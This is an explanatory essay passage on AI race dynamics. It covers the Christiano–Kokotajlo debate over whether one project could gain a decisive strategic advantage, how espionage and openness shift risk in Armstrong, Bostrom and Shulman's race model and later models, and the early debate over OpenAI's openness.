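Bostrom's explanation for how one project could pull ahead was that its productivity might rise abruptly. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely. That increase would bring the team to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time, which he called a modest fraction. A thousandfold increase would bring it to $1 trillion, less than the world spent on its armed forces. A larger project would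 need a proportionally smaller increase, so one that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach $10 trillion.

A reader called diegocaleiro objected that the project would not have to outproduce the world. It might need only enough strength to deal with the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it might steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also needs expensive equipment and trained people. He thought it much more likely that governments would confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than that the firm would plunder the world unpunished.

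He allowed one exception that bears on secrecy. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent of them by value. This would be dangerous if it came as a surprise, but much less so if others had expected it, because they would already have bought into the field. A follower might therefore gain more from knowing how far the leader had got than from stealing any technique.

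The leader could also reveal its advances without meaning to. Another reader, TRIZ-Ingenieur, imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI to trade in financial markets. In this scenario, competitors would notice as soon as the AI became much better than they were, and investigators would arrive before it had learned the other skills needed to rule the world.

### Kokotajlo's reply

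In a 2019 post for AI Impacts, a research group, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. His opponents, as he summarised them, expected many projects to advance together and share progress through "trade and technology stealing". Kokotajlo did not deny that projects would trade and steal, but he thought there was a chance of 30 per cent or more that one of them would still reach a decisive strategic advantage.

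He started from military history, arguing that since the Industrial Revolution a lead of about thirty years had often been enough for a great power to beat everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he reckoned that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a nine in ten chance of beating the entire world of 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead of the others, but if everything happened ten times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year one. If everything happened a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead would be a little under four months.

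He then explained how a project could build such a lead when the rest of the world was inventing more than it was. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish each discovery or keep it secret. Suppose the world has published a thousand ideas, the leading project has kept another hundred secret, and its nearest rival has kept sixty. All the other projects together may hold far more secret ideas than the leader, but each can use only its own and the thousand published ones. The leader has the most ideas to work with, so it makes discoveries a little faster and draws further ahead.

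The model depends on the project keeping its hoarded advances secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common as progress sped up, because people would still work in companies and governments and use much the same internet. New AI tools might help spies, but they might also help those trying to stop them, and he said he was not particularly confident about the result. He noted that the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb despite its spies. England's laws to keep its early industrial technology at home failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than an AI project.

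He also expected that a project could go about five years without selling its inventions. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time, and the parent company kept funding it.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition. Some attract huge investments or are nationalised. They continue to use public research but keep their own secret, and the front-runner is a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks cut this lead to six months midway through the transition, by which time progress is so fast that the leader might well be able to take over the world. Kokotajlo compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead is worth thirty years only if progress is at least sixty times as fast as it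 was then, so the scenario works only in the upper part of his range.

### Objections from readers

Christiano, replying in the comments, questioned whether the leader could keep its advances to itself and stay ahead. He argued that companies sell the use of their inventions and spend the money on inventing more, so one that refused to sell would have less to spend than its competitors and would eventually fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that falling behind might take longer than the leader needed, since it could live on investors' money in the meantime.

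Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that in an economy growing so fast, investors could not keep funding a leading project that earned no income. If AI research took up a tenth of world output, even Google could not afford to. But he also suggested to Kokotajlo that the leader could sell the service and keep the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked the idea, and it weakens Christiano's argument considerably, because Christiano expected the need for revenue to make the leader share its advances. Distillation limits how well this works for AI, since customers can record a model's answers and train their own models on them.

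Christiano also asked whether Kokotajlo was assuming that the leader could spy on others while they could not spy on it. Kokotajlo said he was, if the others had formed a large coalition. A coalition covering much of the world economy includes a great many people, some of whom will sell or give away its secrets, whereas a single company has fewer people to watch. The assumption is reasonable when the leader faces a loose alliance of firms, but less convincing when it faces a state with a large intelligence service, which can concentrate on the one company and may need only a few sources inside it.

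Others doubted that the thirty-year figure fitted AI projects. Kokotajlo had taken it from countries that already controlled a large share of the world's wealth and armies, and one reader objected that a much smaller organisation would need a longer lead to do the same. Kokotajlo pointed to Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico with a tiny force. Another commenter thought the Germany of 1939, if moved back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the world could not yet have supplied its tanks. An AI company that depends on other firms for chips and electricity might have a similar weakness.

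A reader also suggested that thieves would have too little time to benefit. During the Industrial Revolution, thirty years was plenty for people to understand and reproduce what they had taken, but 0.3 years might not be enough to learn to use stolen code as skilfully as the people who wrote it. Someone else replied that automated testing would probably speed up this learning along with everything else. The delay matters much less if the thief uses a finished system as it is.

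Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He and Kokotajlo still disagreed mostly about companies. Kokotajlo thought a company could win, perhaps by gaining influence over a government instead of fighting it.

### A four-month lead at three speeds

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. His hoarding model showed the leader getting further and further ahead of its rival in ideas, but when everyone is finding ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ones to stay the same number of months ahead.

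Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its nearest follower. The table shows the value of that lead at three speeds if it stays four months long, and the lead that Kokotajlo's thirty-year rule would require. The last column shows how long the follower would need to find the leader's extra ideas if the leader instead had only as many as it could find in four months at the normal rate.

| Speed of progress | Value of a lead that stays at four months | Lead needed to equal thirty years | Time to close a gap of four months' normal progress |
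|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months of progress | 30 years | 4 months |
| 10 times normal | 3 years 4 months | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 times normal | 33 years 4 months | 3.6 months | About 29 hours |

By Kokotajlo's standard, the four-month lead is enough for a takeover only at ninety times normal speed or more. At ten times normal speed it is far too short, and at a hundred times it is long enough with about twelve days to spare.

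Whether a project keeps a four-month lead as progress accelerates depends on where the acceleration comes from. If each project speeds up only when its own work reaches a certain stage, the follower gets there four months later and remains four months behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. If the acceleration comes from research that everyone can read, or tools that everyone can buy, both projects speed up on the same day, and the follower is soon only hours or days behind.

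In his illustration, 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources and 10 per cent from its own staff. Because the public ideas also speed up its rivals, the leader gets slightly further ahead in technology, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. He still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough, though he did not show how he arrived at this figure.

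Theft shortens the lead further. Suppose a follower has a source who passes on everything the leader develops, two months late, and can use it immediately. The lead can then never exceed two months, however fast the leader works. At a hundred times normal speed, two months of work equals 16 years and 8 months of progress at the normal rate, a larger gap than any in Bostrom's table of technology races but well short of Kokotajlo's thirty-year threshold. Spies working at today's speed could therefore hold the leader below that threshold if their access was complete and continuous. With occasional or partial access, slow spies would fall further behind as research sped up. A commenter on the review argued that hoarding would become easier for this reason. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would make up for the automatic shrinking of its lead.

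In 2019 he had assumed that a project might go between 0.3 and three years without a leak. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that security experts at major AI laboratories had told him they were "probably penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). His account is second-hand, the experts were guessing, and an intruder who can read a company's email may be unable to reach its model weights. But if the experts are right, a rival state already has access to some of the projects most likely to lead, and its spies would only have to maintain it.

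## What spying does in a mathematical model of an AI race

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo were mainly concerned with whether one project could stay ahead of the rest. A project that cannot stay ahead may also become less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this, in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. The paper does not mention spies, but its results depend on the size of the leader's lead and on what the teams know about one another, and a spy can change both. Its formulas can therefore be used to estimate roughly how much harm spying could do.

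### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

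A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a successful AI, each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out greater enmity, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

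Because safety is subtracted from a team's score, the model measures capability and safety in the same units. A lead is a difference in capability, not in time. If the leader is 0.4 ahead, a follower can match the leader's score by choosing a safety level 0.4 lower, which makes disaster 40 percentage points more likely if the follower wins than if the leader does. The maximum capability, *μ*, therefore determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When *μ* is large, the most capable team usually wins, however few precautions the others take. When it is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and end up taking no precautions.

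Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggested that real teams might reach it gradually, each lowering its safety a little whenever the others did.

### How much safety a lead buys

If every team knows every team's capability, only the top two matter: the leader and a follower that is behind by Δ. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, and the follower expects to receive *s*(1 − *e*). Or the follower can set its own safety just below *s* − Δ. It then has the higher score, builds the AI itself and expects to receive about *s* − Δ.

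The follower is indifferent between its two options when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = Δ/*e*. More caution would give the follower a reason to overtake the leader, and less would add unnecessary risk. The leader therefore chooses *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), where 1 is complete safety. The paper gives the same formula.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later derived this formula as a special case of a more general model. They also found that the follower's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's. When the lead is smaller than *e*, the two then have the same score, so the leader can't be any safer without falling behind.

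With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the follower steals enough to halve the lead to 0.2, the leader still wins, but its safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues drew curves and did not work through cases like this one. The worked figures here and below are new arithmetic from their formulas, unless credited to someone else.

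The risk in this formula depends only on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so halving the lead raises the risk as much as doubling the enmity. A theft that also makes the teams more hostile raises the risk in both ways. In the example, if the lead fell to 0.2 and enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk would be 75 per cent.

### What the teams know

The paper also considers a setting in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew how much money and staff they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. In this setting, all the teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

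Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*μ*. If the team wins, the chance of disaster is also higher by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. This too agrees with the paper. When *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, two teams are both completely safe and there is no risk, but with five teams safety falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent.

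In the remaining setting, private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more care because they expect to be ahead. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability.

Knowing a rival's capability can make a leader more careful when the gap between them is large and less careful when it is small. Suppose *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and the two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2. A leader who knows both capabilities takes no risk, while one who knows only its own chooses a safety of 0.6 and runs a 40 per cent risk. If the capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the leader who knows both chooses a safety of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk, while the one who knows only its own chooses 0.95 and runs a 5 per cent risk.

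Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information usually does harm, and called this "the curse of too much information". In their model, when information is private, the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak, because a strong team would have won more safely. When information is public, the winner takes large risks if the second team is close to the first. As *μ* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

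"Racing to the Precipice" noted an exception, which is that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. It suggested encouraging teams to share what they know in those cases and to keep it secret in others, though it warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### Stealing progress and learning of it

Spies can steal techniques, which raises the follower's capability and shrinks Δ. They can also learn how far the leader has got, which does not change Δ but moves the race from private towards public information. Armstrong and colleagues compared races with different information but never let one team's capability pass to another. Their paper therefore covers only the second effect, and studying the first means reducing Δ by hand.

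The table shows the risk of disaster in a race between two teams, averaged over the capabilities that chance might give them. The last column assumes that both teams know how their capabilities compare and that the follower has stolen enough to close half the gap.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information | Public information, half the gap stolen |
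|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 94% | 67% | 83% |

In the first row, the average gap between two teams is two-thirds of a unit. Under public information, a quarter of races have a gap of more than 1 and carry no risk. The others carry an average risk of 56 per cent, so the overall risk is 42 per cent. After the theft, the average gap is one-third of a unit and no gap is larger than 1. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so safety also averages one-third and the average risk is 67 per cent.

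Private information is probably the most realistic starting point, since an AI company has some idea of its own abilities. In the first row, a spy who only reports on progress raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, and one who also steals enough to close half the gap raises it to 67 per cent. The theft adds nearly three times as much risk as the reports. In the third row, the reports alone reduce the risk by 11 percentage points, but the theft more than cancels that reduction.

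The last row describes an unusual race, between teams that are almost equally able and hardly mind losing to each other. Even a spy who closes half the gap between them makes this race safer than it was under private information. So spying is not always harmful in this model, but teams with so little enmity would have little reason to spy.

The last column assumes that the leader knows about the theft. In the earlier example, enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4. If theft cuts the lead to 0.2 without the leader noticing, the leader keeps its safety at 0.8. The follower can then win by choosing a safety just below 0.6, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.6, compared with 0.4 if it lets the leader win. It therefore does so, and the risk of disaster is about 40 per cent. If the leader discovers the theft, it cuts its safety to 0.4 and wins, with a 60 per cent risk.

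Discovering the theft makes things worse in this case because the leader can respond only by cutting corners. A real company could improve its security, go to court or ask its government for help. Still, the example suggests that a company that learns of a theft should be wary of concluding that it has to hurry.

### When knowledge calms a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that the 2013 results depend on an unrealistic assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. They replaced it with a formula that makes winning partly a matter of luck. In their model of two states, the probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

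e^(*m k_i*) / (e^(*m k_i*) + e^(*m k_j*)),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and the e on this line is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. If it is zero, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As it grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win and the model turns into the 2013 one.

If two states have equal scores and one lowers its safety by 0.1, that state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent when decisiveness is 2, and to 88 per cent when it is 20. The smaller gain is hardly worth an extra 10 percentage points of risk, so two close rivals who can see each other have much less reason to cut corners when decisiveness is low and luck plays a large part.

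In the plotted case, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, private information was more dangerous than public information when decisiveness was below 6 and less dangerous above it. For the same values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of just under 50 per cent in both settings. Having no information was never more dangerous than having private information. When decisiveness was close to zero, nobody took any risks.

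Revealing capabilities can calm a race if progress is uncertain enough, or if the laggard learns that it is too far behind for cutting corners to help. If capabilities stay private, a weak state may guess that it is behind and gamble to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that their public setting could also describe a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep, so the same conditions determine whether a spy's reports on a rival's progress would calm the race.

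Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with historical cases, which are uneven. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than a thousand missiles by 1965.

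Their example of dangerous knowledge is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower treated the American satellite programme as urgent only after the launch. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme from the 1970s until it dismantled it in 1990 and 1991, and its secrecy avoided a race. These cases fit the prediction that news of a close rival speeds up a race. However, Sputnik also showed the public that the Soviet Union was ahead, and political embarrassment could explain the American reaction without any calculation of the odds.

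It is hard to tell how decisive a race to build powerful AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching a wide space of ideas and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. The race to build the atomic bomb went from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the American and British governments were confident that they could build one.

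In a summary written for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 predictions. They attributed this to uncertainty. The laboratories may also have had little enmity towards one another, or have thought the race was far from over. Uncertainty probably mattered less once developers could make better systems mainly by training larger versions of existing ones. A stolen recipe would reduce the thief's uncertainty further by showing which approach worked.

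They also changed the 2013 model so that the loser could cause a disaster too. This matters for espionage because a thief that loses the race may still run what it stole. They gave the winner's precautions a weight between one half and one, and gave the loser's the remainder. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. With *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and no information, the 2013 formula gives no risk of disaster, but if both teams' precautions count equally and the higher score still always wins, the risk is 50 per cent.

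Other work gives reason to doubt that laggards become more careful when they learn they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players knew when they were behind, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game cannot show how a company or a state would behave with far more at stake.

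Whether theft makes a race more dangerous may depend on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when hostility is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A successful theft is one way to catch up, so it might remove that restraint. When hostility is high, however, a wide gap is more dangerous in their model than a narrow one, because a laggard that is far behind sees recklessness as its only chance. A theft that narrowed the gap could then make the race safer.

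### The argument against letting spies in

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* applied the 2013 model to spies. In that model, risk is highest when enmity is high, the projects know about one another's progress and the leader has only a small lead. The essay expected spying to increase enmity, reveal more about rivals' progress and shrink the lead, and concluded that, on balance, it probably raises the risk of an existential catastrophe. It therefore suggested that people worried about AI safety might want to help prevent espionage even if they favored neither the spying project nor its victim.

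The author knew of an early version of the model by Stafford and colleagues and accepted that a theft could sometimes reduce risk by evening up a race, but thought the added enmity would outweigh this benefit, because enmity raises risk in both models. The essay quantifies neither effect. Its main evidence that spying can damage cooperation is the discovery of a Soviet atomic spy in 1946, which may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

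According to the essay, spies would probably matter most if the leader owed its position to a few abstract insights of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. They would matter less if the "scaling hypothesis" were true, meaning that developers could produce transformative AI with existing techniques just by making neural networks large enough. A rival would then mostly need computers, although spies could still tell it how to process data, assemble enough computing power, and adjust a large training run so that it works.

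Spies would have most trouble stealing tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot write down. The essay's example is "research taste", the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, which students pick up by working with experienced researchers. A rival project could try to bring the researchers over, but the Soviet Union did not fully trust the spies it brought home from the American programme and made limited use of them. The essay's discussion of what spies could take from an AI project does not consider the weights of a finished model, which could let a rival close most of the gap without any research taste. In the 2013 model, if the leader's lead, Δ, falls to zero, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

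The author also expected AI spies to have different motives from the atomic spies, most of whom acted out of political conviction. Nationalism could still motivate people, including employees who want to help a firm in their home country, and so could a belief that software should be open to all. Money would probably matter more than in the 1940s, because someone who steals from a private company usually risks a lost job or a lawsuit, whereas an atomic spy risked decades in prison or execution.

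Stopping spies can also do harm. The author worried that secrecy would make AI systems harder for outsiders to understand, and could keep safety concerns from reaching everyone who needed to hear them. Background checks might also backfire, because a less careful rival can hire the good researchers a careful project turns away on suspicion. During the Cold War, the United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. The author did not calculate whether these harms exceed the benefits, and advised policymakers to weigh them before making the prevention of espionage a priority.

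### Whether spying makes enemies

One reader of the essay doubted that spying raises enmity, since even allies spy on each other. The reader thought nearly all the hostility in a race for powerful AI would come from wanting to own the result, or from believing that an AI aligned with the other side would be worse than a random one, and called spying "pretty small potatoes" by comparison. The reader acknowledged that companies get angry about industrial espionage but was not sure it changed how hard they competed, and saw governments' outrage over captured spies as mostly ritual.

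The author replied that governments assume others are spying on them and hardly react to spies they have already allowed for, but that an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive post would probably raise enmity a great deal, though how much would depend on the government and the circumstances.

The formula *s* = Δ/*e* suggests that this disagreement matters more between friendlier rivals than between bitter enemies. If two rivals already have an enmity of 0.9 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, raising the enmity to 1 increases the risk only from 56 to 60 per cent. Halving the lead instead would increase it to 78 per cent. The reader's doubts therefore do little to weaken the case against espionage between bitter enemies, since most of the harm comes from losing the lead. Enmity has further to rise between friendlier rivals, such as two companies in one country or two allied states. If it goes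 from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk with the same lead increases from 20 to 33 per cent.

The reader also objected that game theory leaves out most of what rivals could do. A state that suspected another of being far ahead might attack it, and a company might lobby for restrictions on a competitor or try to deprive it of resources. The author found this point interesting but was not sure that it was correct or that the models should include it. If followers can attack, a large lead may be less safe than the 2013 model implies, because it gives them a reason to act before the leader finishes.

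The reader also objected that a large lead encourages caution only if the leader knows it has one, and asked how it would know if everyone kept their secrets and nobody spied. The sensible assumption, on this view, would be that rivals were at least as far along, and a leader who assumed this would spend as little as possible on safety. The model partly supports the objection. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 1.2 and a rival at 0.2 ran a 40 per cent risk when it did not know the rival's capability and none when it did. But a leader in the model reasons from its own capability instead of assuming the worst, and a strong one takes considerable care even without information about the others.

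The author replied by distinguishing a project's techniques from its achievements. Projects could keep their methods secret while everyone knew roughly how capable their systems were, and the leader would then know the size of its lead without anyone having to spy. The reader asked how rivals could arrange to disclose their capabilities honestly and credibly, and the exchange ended there.

The same problem appears in later models that follow a race over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), others can see an AI company's internal systems only after a delay, which is also when those systems begin to produce profits and risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports Fudenberg and Koh's finding that when two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace. A spy who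 reported on a rival's progress without stealing anything might therefore make it easier for both firms to hold back.

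## What openness gives away and what secrecy costs

A leader can also give its lead away by publishing its work. When OpenAI launched as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, its founders promised to publish everything it developed. Within months Bostrom had written what he believed was the first academic analysis of such a policy, and Bostrom (2017) made the same argument in *Global Policy*. The paper mostly uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code into the public domain and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. A rival who downloads such a release gets much the same material as one who steals it, so the paper also describes the position of a leader whose secrets have been stolen or leaked.

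### A race in which everyone has the code

Bostrom expected openness to make the last stage of a race closer, because publication removes most of what makes one developer faster than another. Developers would still differ in computing power and data, which would largely decide the order in which they finished. When OpenAI launched, Lawrence raised the question of data in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, calling open algorithms only a first step. Bostrom was less sure how much data would matter, since many data sets are useful for only one application and researchers can often use others instead.

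Computing power is for sale, many countries have it, and governments can control it to some extent. If computing power decided the race, influence over the future would roughly follow existing wealth and power. A closed race leaves more room for luck, and Bostrom thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery on its own than to get hold of most of the world's computers.

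In Bostrom's example, the leader has to do six months of control work once its AI is otherwise finished. Openness would leave little time for that work. If the leader publishes everything and a follower needs two months to get the code running on its own machines, then for the last four months the follower has an equally capable system without the controls, and can keep improving it. The leader's better researchers would not help, because their results are public too. Without a large advantage in computing power, the leader can pause for control work only for as long as copying takes before it loses its lead.

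More rivals make this worse. Bostrom wrote that a large enough pool of competitors would probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 73 per cent with three rivals but only 35 per cent with ten.

The leader also loses the option of using a safer but weaker system. If everyone has the same code, a leader whose safe AI runs a hundred times slower needs about a hundred times its rivals' computing power to do the same work. A leader with a real advantage might need to accept this handicap only until it found a better control method or persuaded other countries to join in banning the faster, unsafe systems.

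A close race lowers the chance that a small group controls the future, but Bostrom pointed out that it also makes a singleton less likely, which he thought might be catastrophic. A divided world might be unable to stop someone from releasing, for example, an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to defend against.

His overall judgement depended on whom the policy is meant to help. If future generations matter as much as the living, he thought a closer race was probably harmful, because it raises the risk of an existential catastrophe. It looked better for people alive now, because almost 1 per cent of them die each year and so have reason to want powerful AI soon. Getting some share of a very rich future also matters more to each of them than getting a large one.

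### Counting the missing ideas

Openness also affects how much a large organisation gains from its size. Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* ideas, and each researcher hits on each idea at a rate of *r* per year, independently of the others. The probability that a lone researcher finds a given idea within *y* years is

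*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*),

where e is again 2.718, not enmity. The probability of finding all the ideas is *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers, the probability of finding a given idea is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*),

and that of finding all of them is *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

The table uses an *ry* of 0.1, which could mean a rate of 1 per cent a year over ten years, and a group of ten members. Bostrom did not put numbers into the formula.

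| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher finds them all | Group of ten finds them all | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.91% | 40% | 44 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | 293 to 1 |

If a project needs one more idea, ten people are less than ten times as likely to find it as one person, because several of them may find the same thing. If it needs three, the group's advantage on each idea multiplies, and it is almost three hundred times as likely to find them all. Bostrom concluded that perfectly closed development would strongly favour large organisations. If development is open and the winner only has to add one last idea to those already shared, a group's chances grow roughly in proportion to its size.

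An open field also has many outsiders. If a hundred lone researchers work separately and all lack three ideas, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is about 8 per cent. If publication has given them two of the three, the chance that at least one finds the third is over 99.9 per cent. The group of ten is still far more likely to finish than any particular outsider, but at least one outsider will almost certainly finish in the same period.

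A leak has a similar effect, except that it may reach only one rival. Suppose the group has found two of the three ideas and kept them secret, and has a 63 per cent chance of finding the last one. A lone outsider with none of them has a 0.09 per cent chance of finishing, so the group is about 730 times as likely to finish. If one idea leaks to the outsider, the outsider's chance rises to 0.9 per cent and the ratio falls to 70 to 1. If both leak, the outsider's chance rises to 9.5 per cent and the ratio falls to 6.6 to 1. The group's own chance stays at 63 per cent throughout, so it could not detect the leaks from its own progress.

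A rival group of ten depends less on leaks. It has a 25 per cent chance with none of the ideas, 40 per cent with one and 63 per cent with two, which puts it level with the leader. A leak therefore helps a small project's prospects most, but leaking to a large rival is still more dangerous.

These figures assume that only ideas are missing. Bostrom had in mind what he called a hardware overhang, in which the world already has enough computing power for a very capable AI and lacks only the algorithm. If computing power is scarce, a lone researcher who knows all three ideas still cannot build the system.

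### Different kinds of openness

Bostrom gave a separate verdict on each kind of thing that a developer can disclose.

| What the developer discloses | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good for now, probably harmful near the end of a race | Useful techniques spread sooner, but a leader later loses its room to slow down |
| Data | Similar to science and code | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
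| Safety methods and risk analysis | Clearly good | Outsiders can use and improve them, provided they do not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may become more intense |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Trust grows, and projects with widely attractive goals gain support |

The worry about disclosing capabilities comes from the 2013 race model, in which teams usually become less careful when they know a close rival's position. Disclosing them would also make it easier for a government to see when and where to take over a leading project. Publishing science and code would instead discourage a takeover, because there would be less to seize.

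Bostrom thought the best policy on sharing science and code might change over time. If very powerful AI is a long way off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. A project could therefore start open, benefit from openness while sharing does little to reduce its lead, and close later. He saw two drawbacks. A project that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share powerful AI, and such a promise was a main reason to favour openness. It may also be easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, so starting open could give up an option.

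### The argument over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders argued for openness because they thought a single winner would be dangerous. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world, an odd model for an open laboratory because the original project was so secret.

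When OpenAI launched, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Levy asked whether an open laboratory would also help "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that good people and their many AIs would contain the occasional bad actor, just as the decent majority of people does now. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else was much more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or the wrong person got hold of it.

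Six days after the interview, the blogger Scott Alexander published his objections on Slate Star Codex in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He replaced Dr Evil with Dr Good and Dr Amoral. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will spend years testing his system. Dr Amoral wants to finish first and does not worry about safety, so he wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes his designs before he has finished testing them, Dr Amoral can download and run them, and the most careless person in the world then sets the pace for everybody.

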